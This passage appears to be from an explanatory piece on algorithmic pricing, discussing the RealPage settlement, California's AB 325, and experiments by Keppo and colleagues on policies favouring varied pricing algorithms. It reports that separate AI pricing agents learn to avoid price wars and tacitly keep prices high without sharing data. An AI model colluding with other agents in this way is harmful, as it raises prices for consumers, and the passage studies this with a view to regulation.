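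RealPage's settlement and AB 325 deal mainly with what sellers share. Two sellers with separate pricing agents may share nothing and still end up with high prices because each agent has learned to avoid a price war. Keppo and colleagues suggest policies that encourage a variety of algorithms, and they want authorities reviewing mergers to consider whether a deal would make sellers' pricing objectives more alike. In their experiments, differences in patience lowered prices but differences in model size did not, which shows that the right kind of variety is hard to choose.
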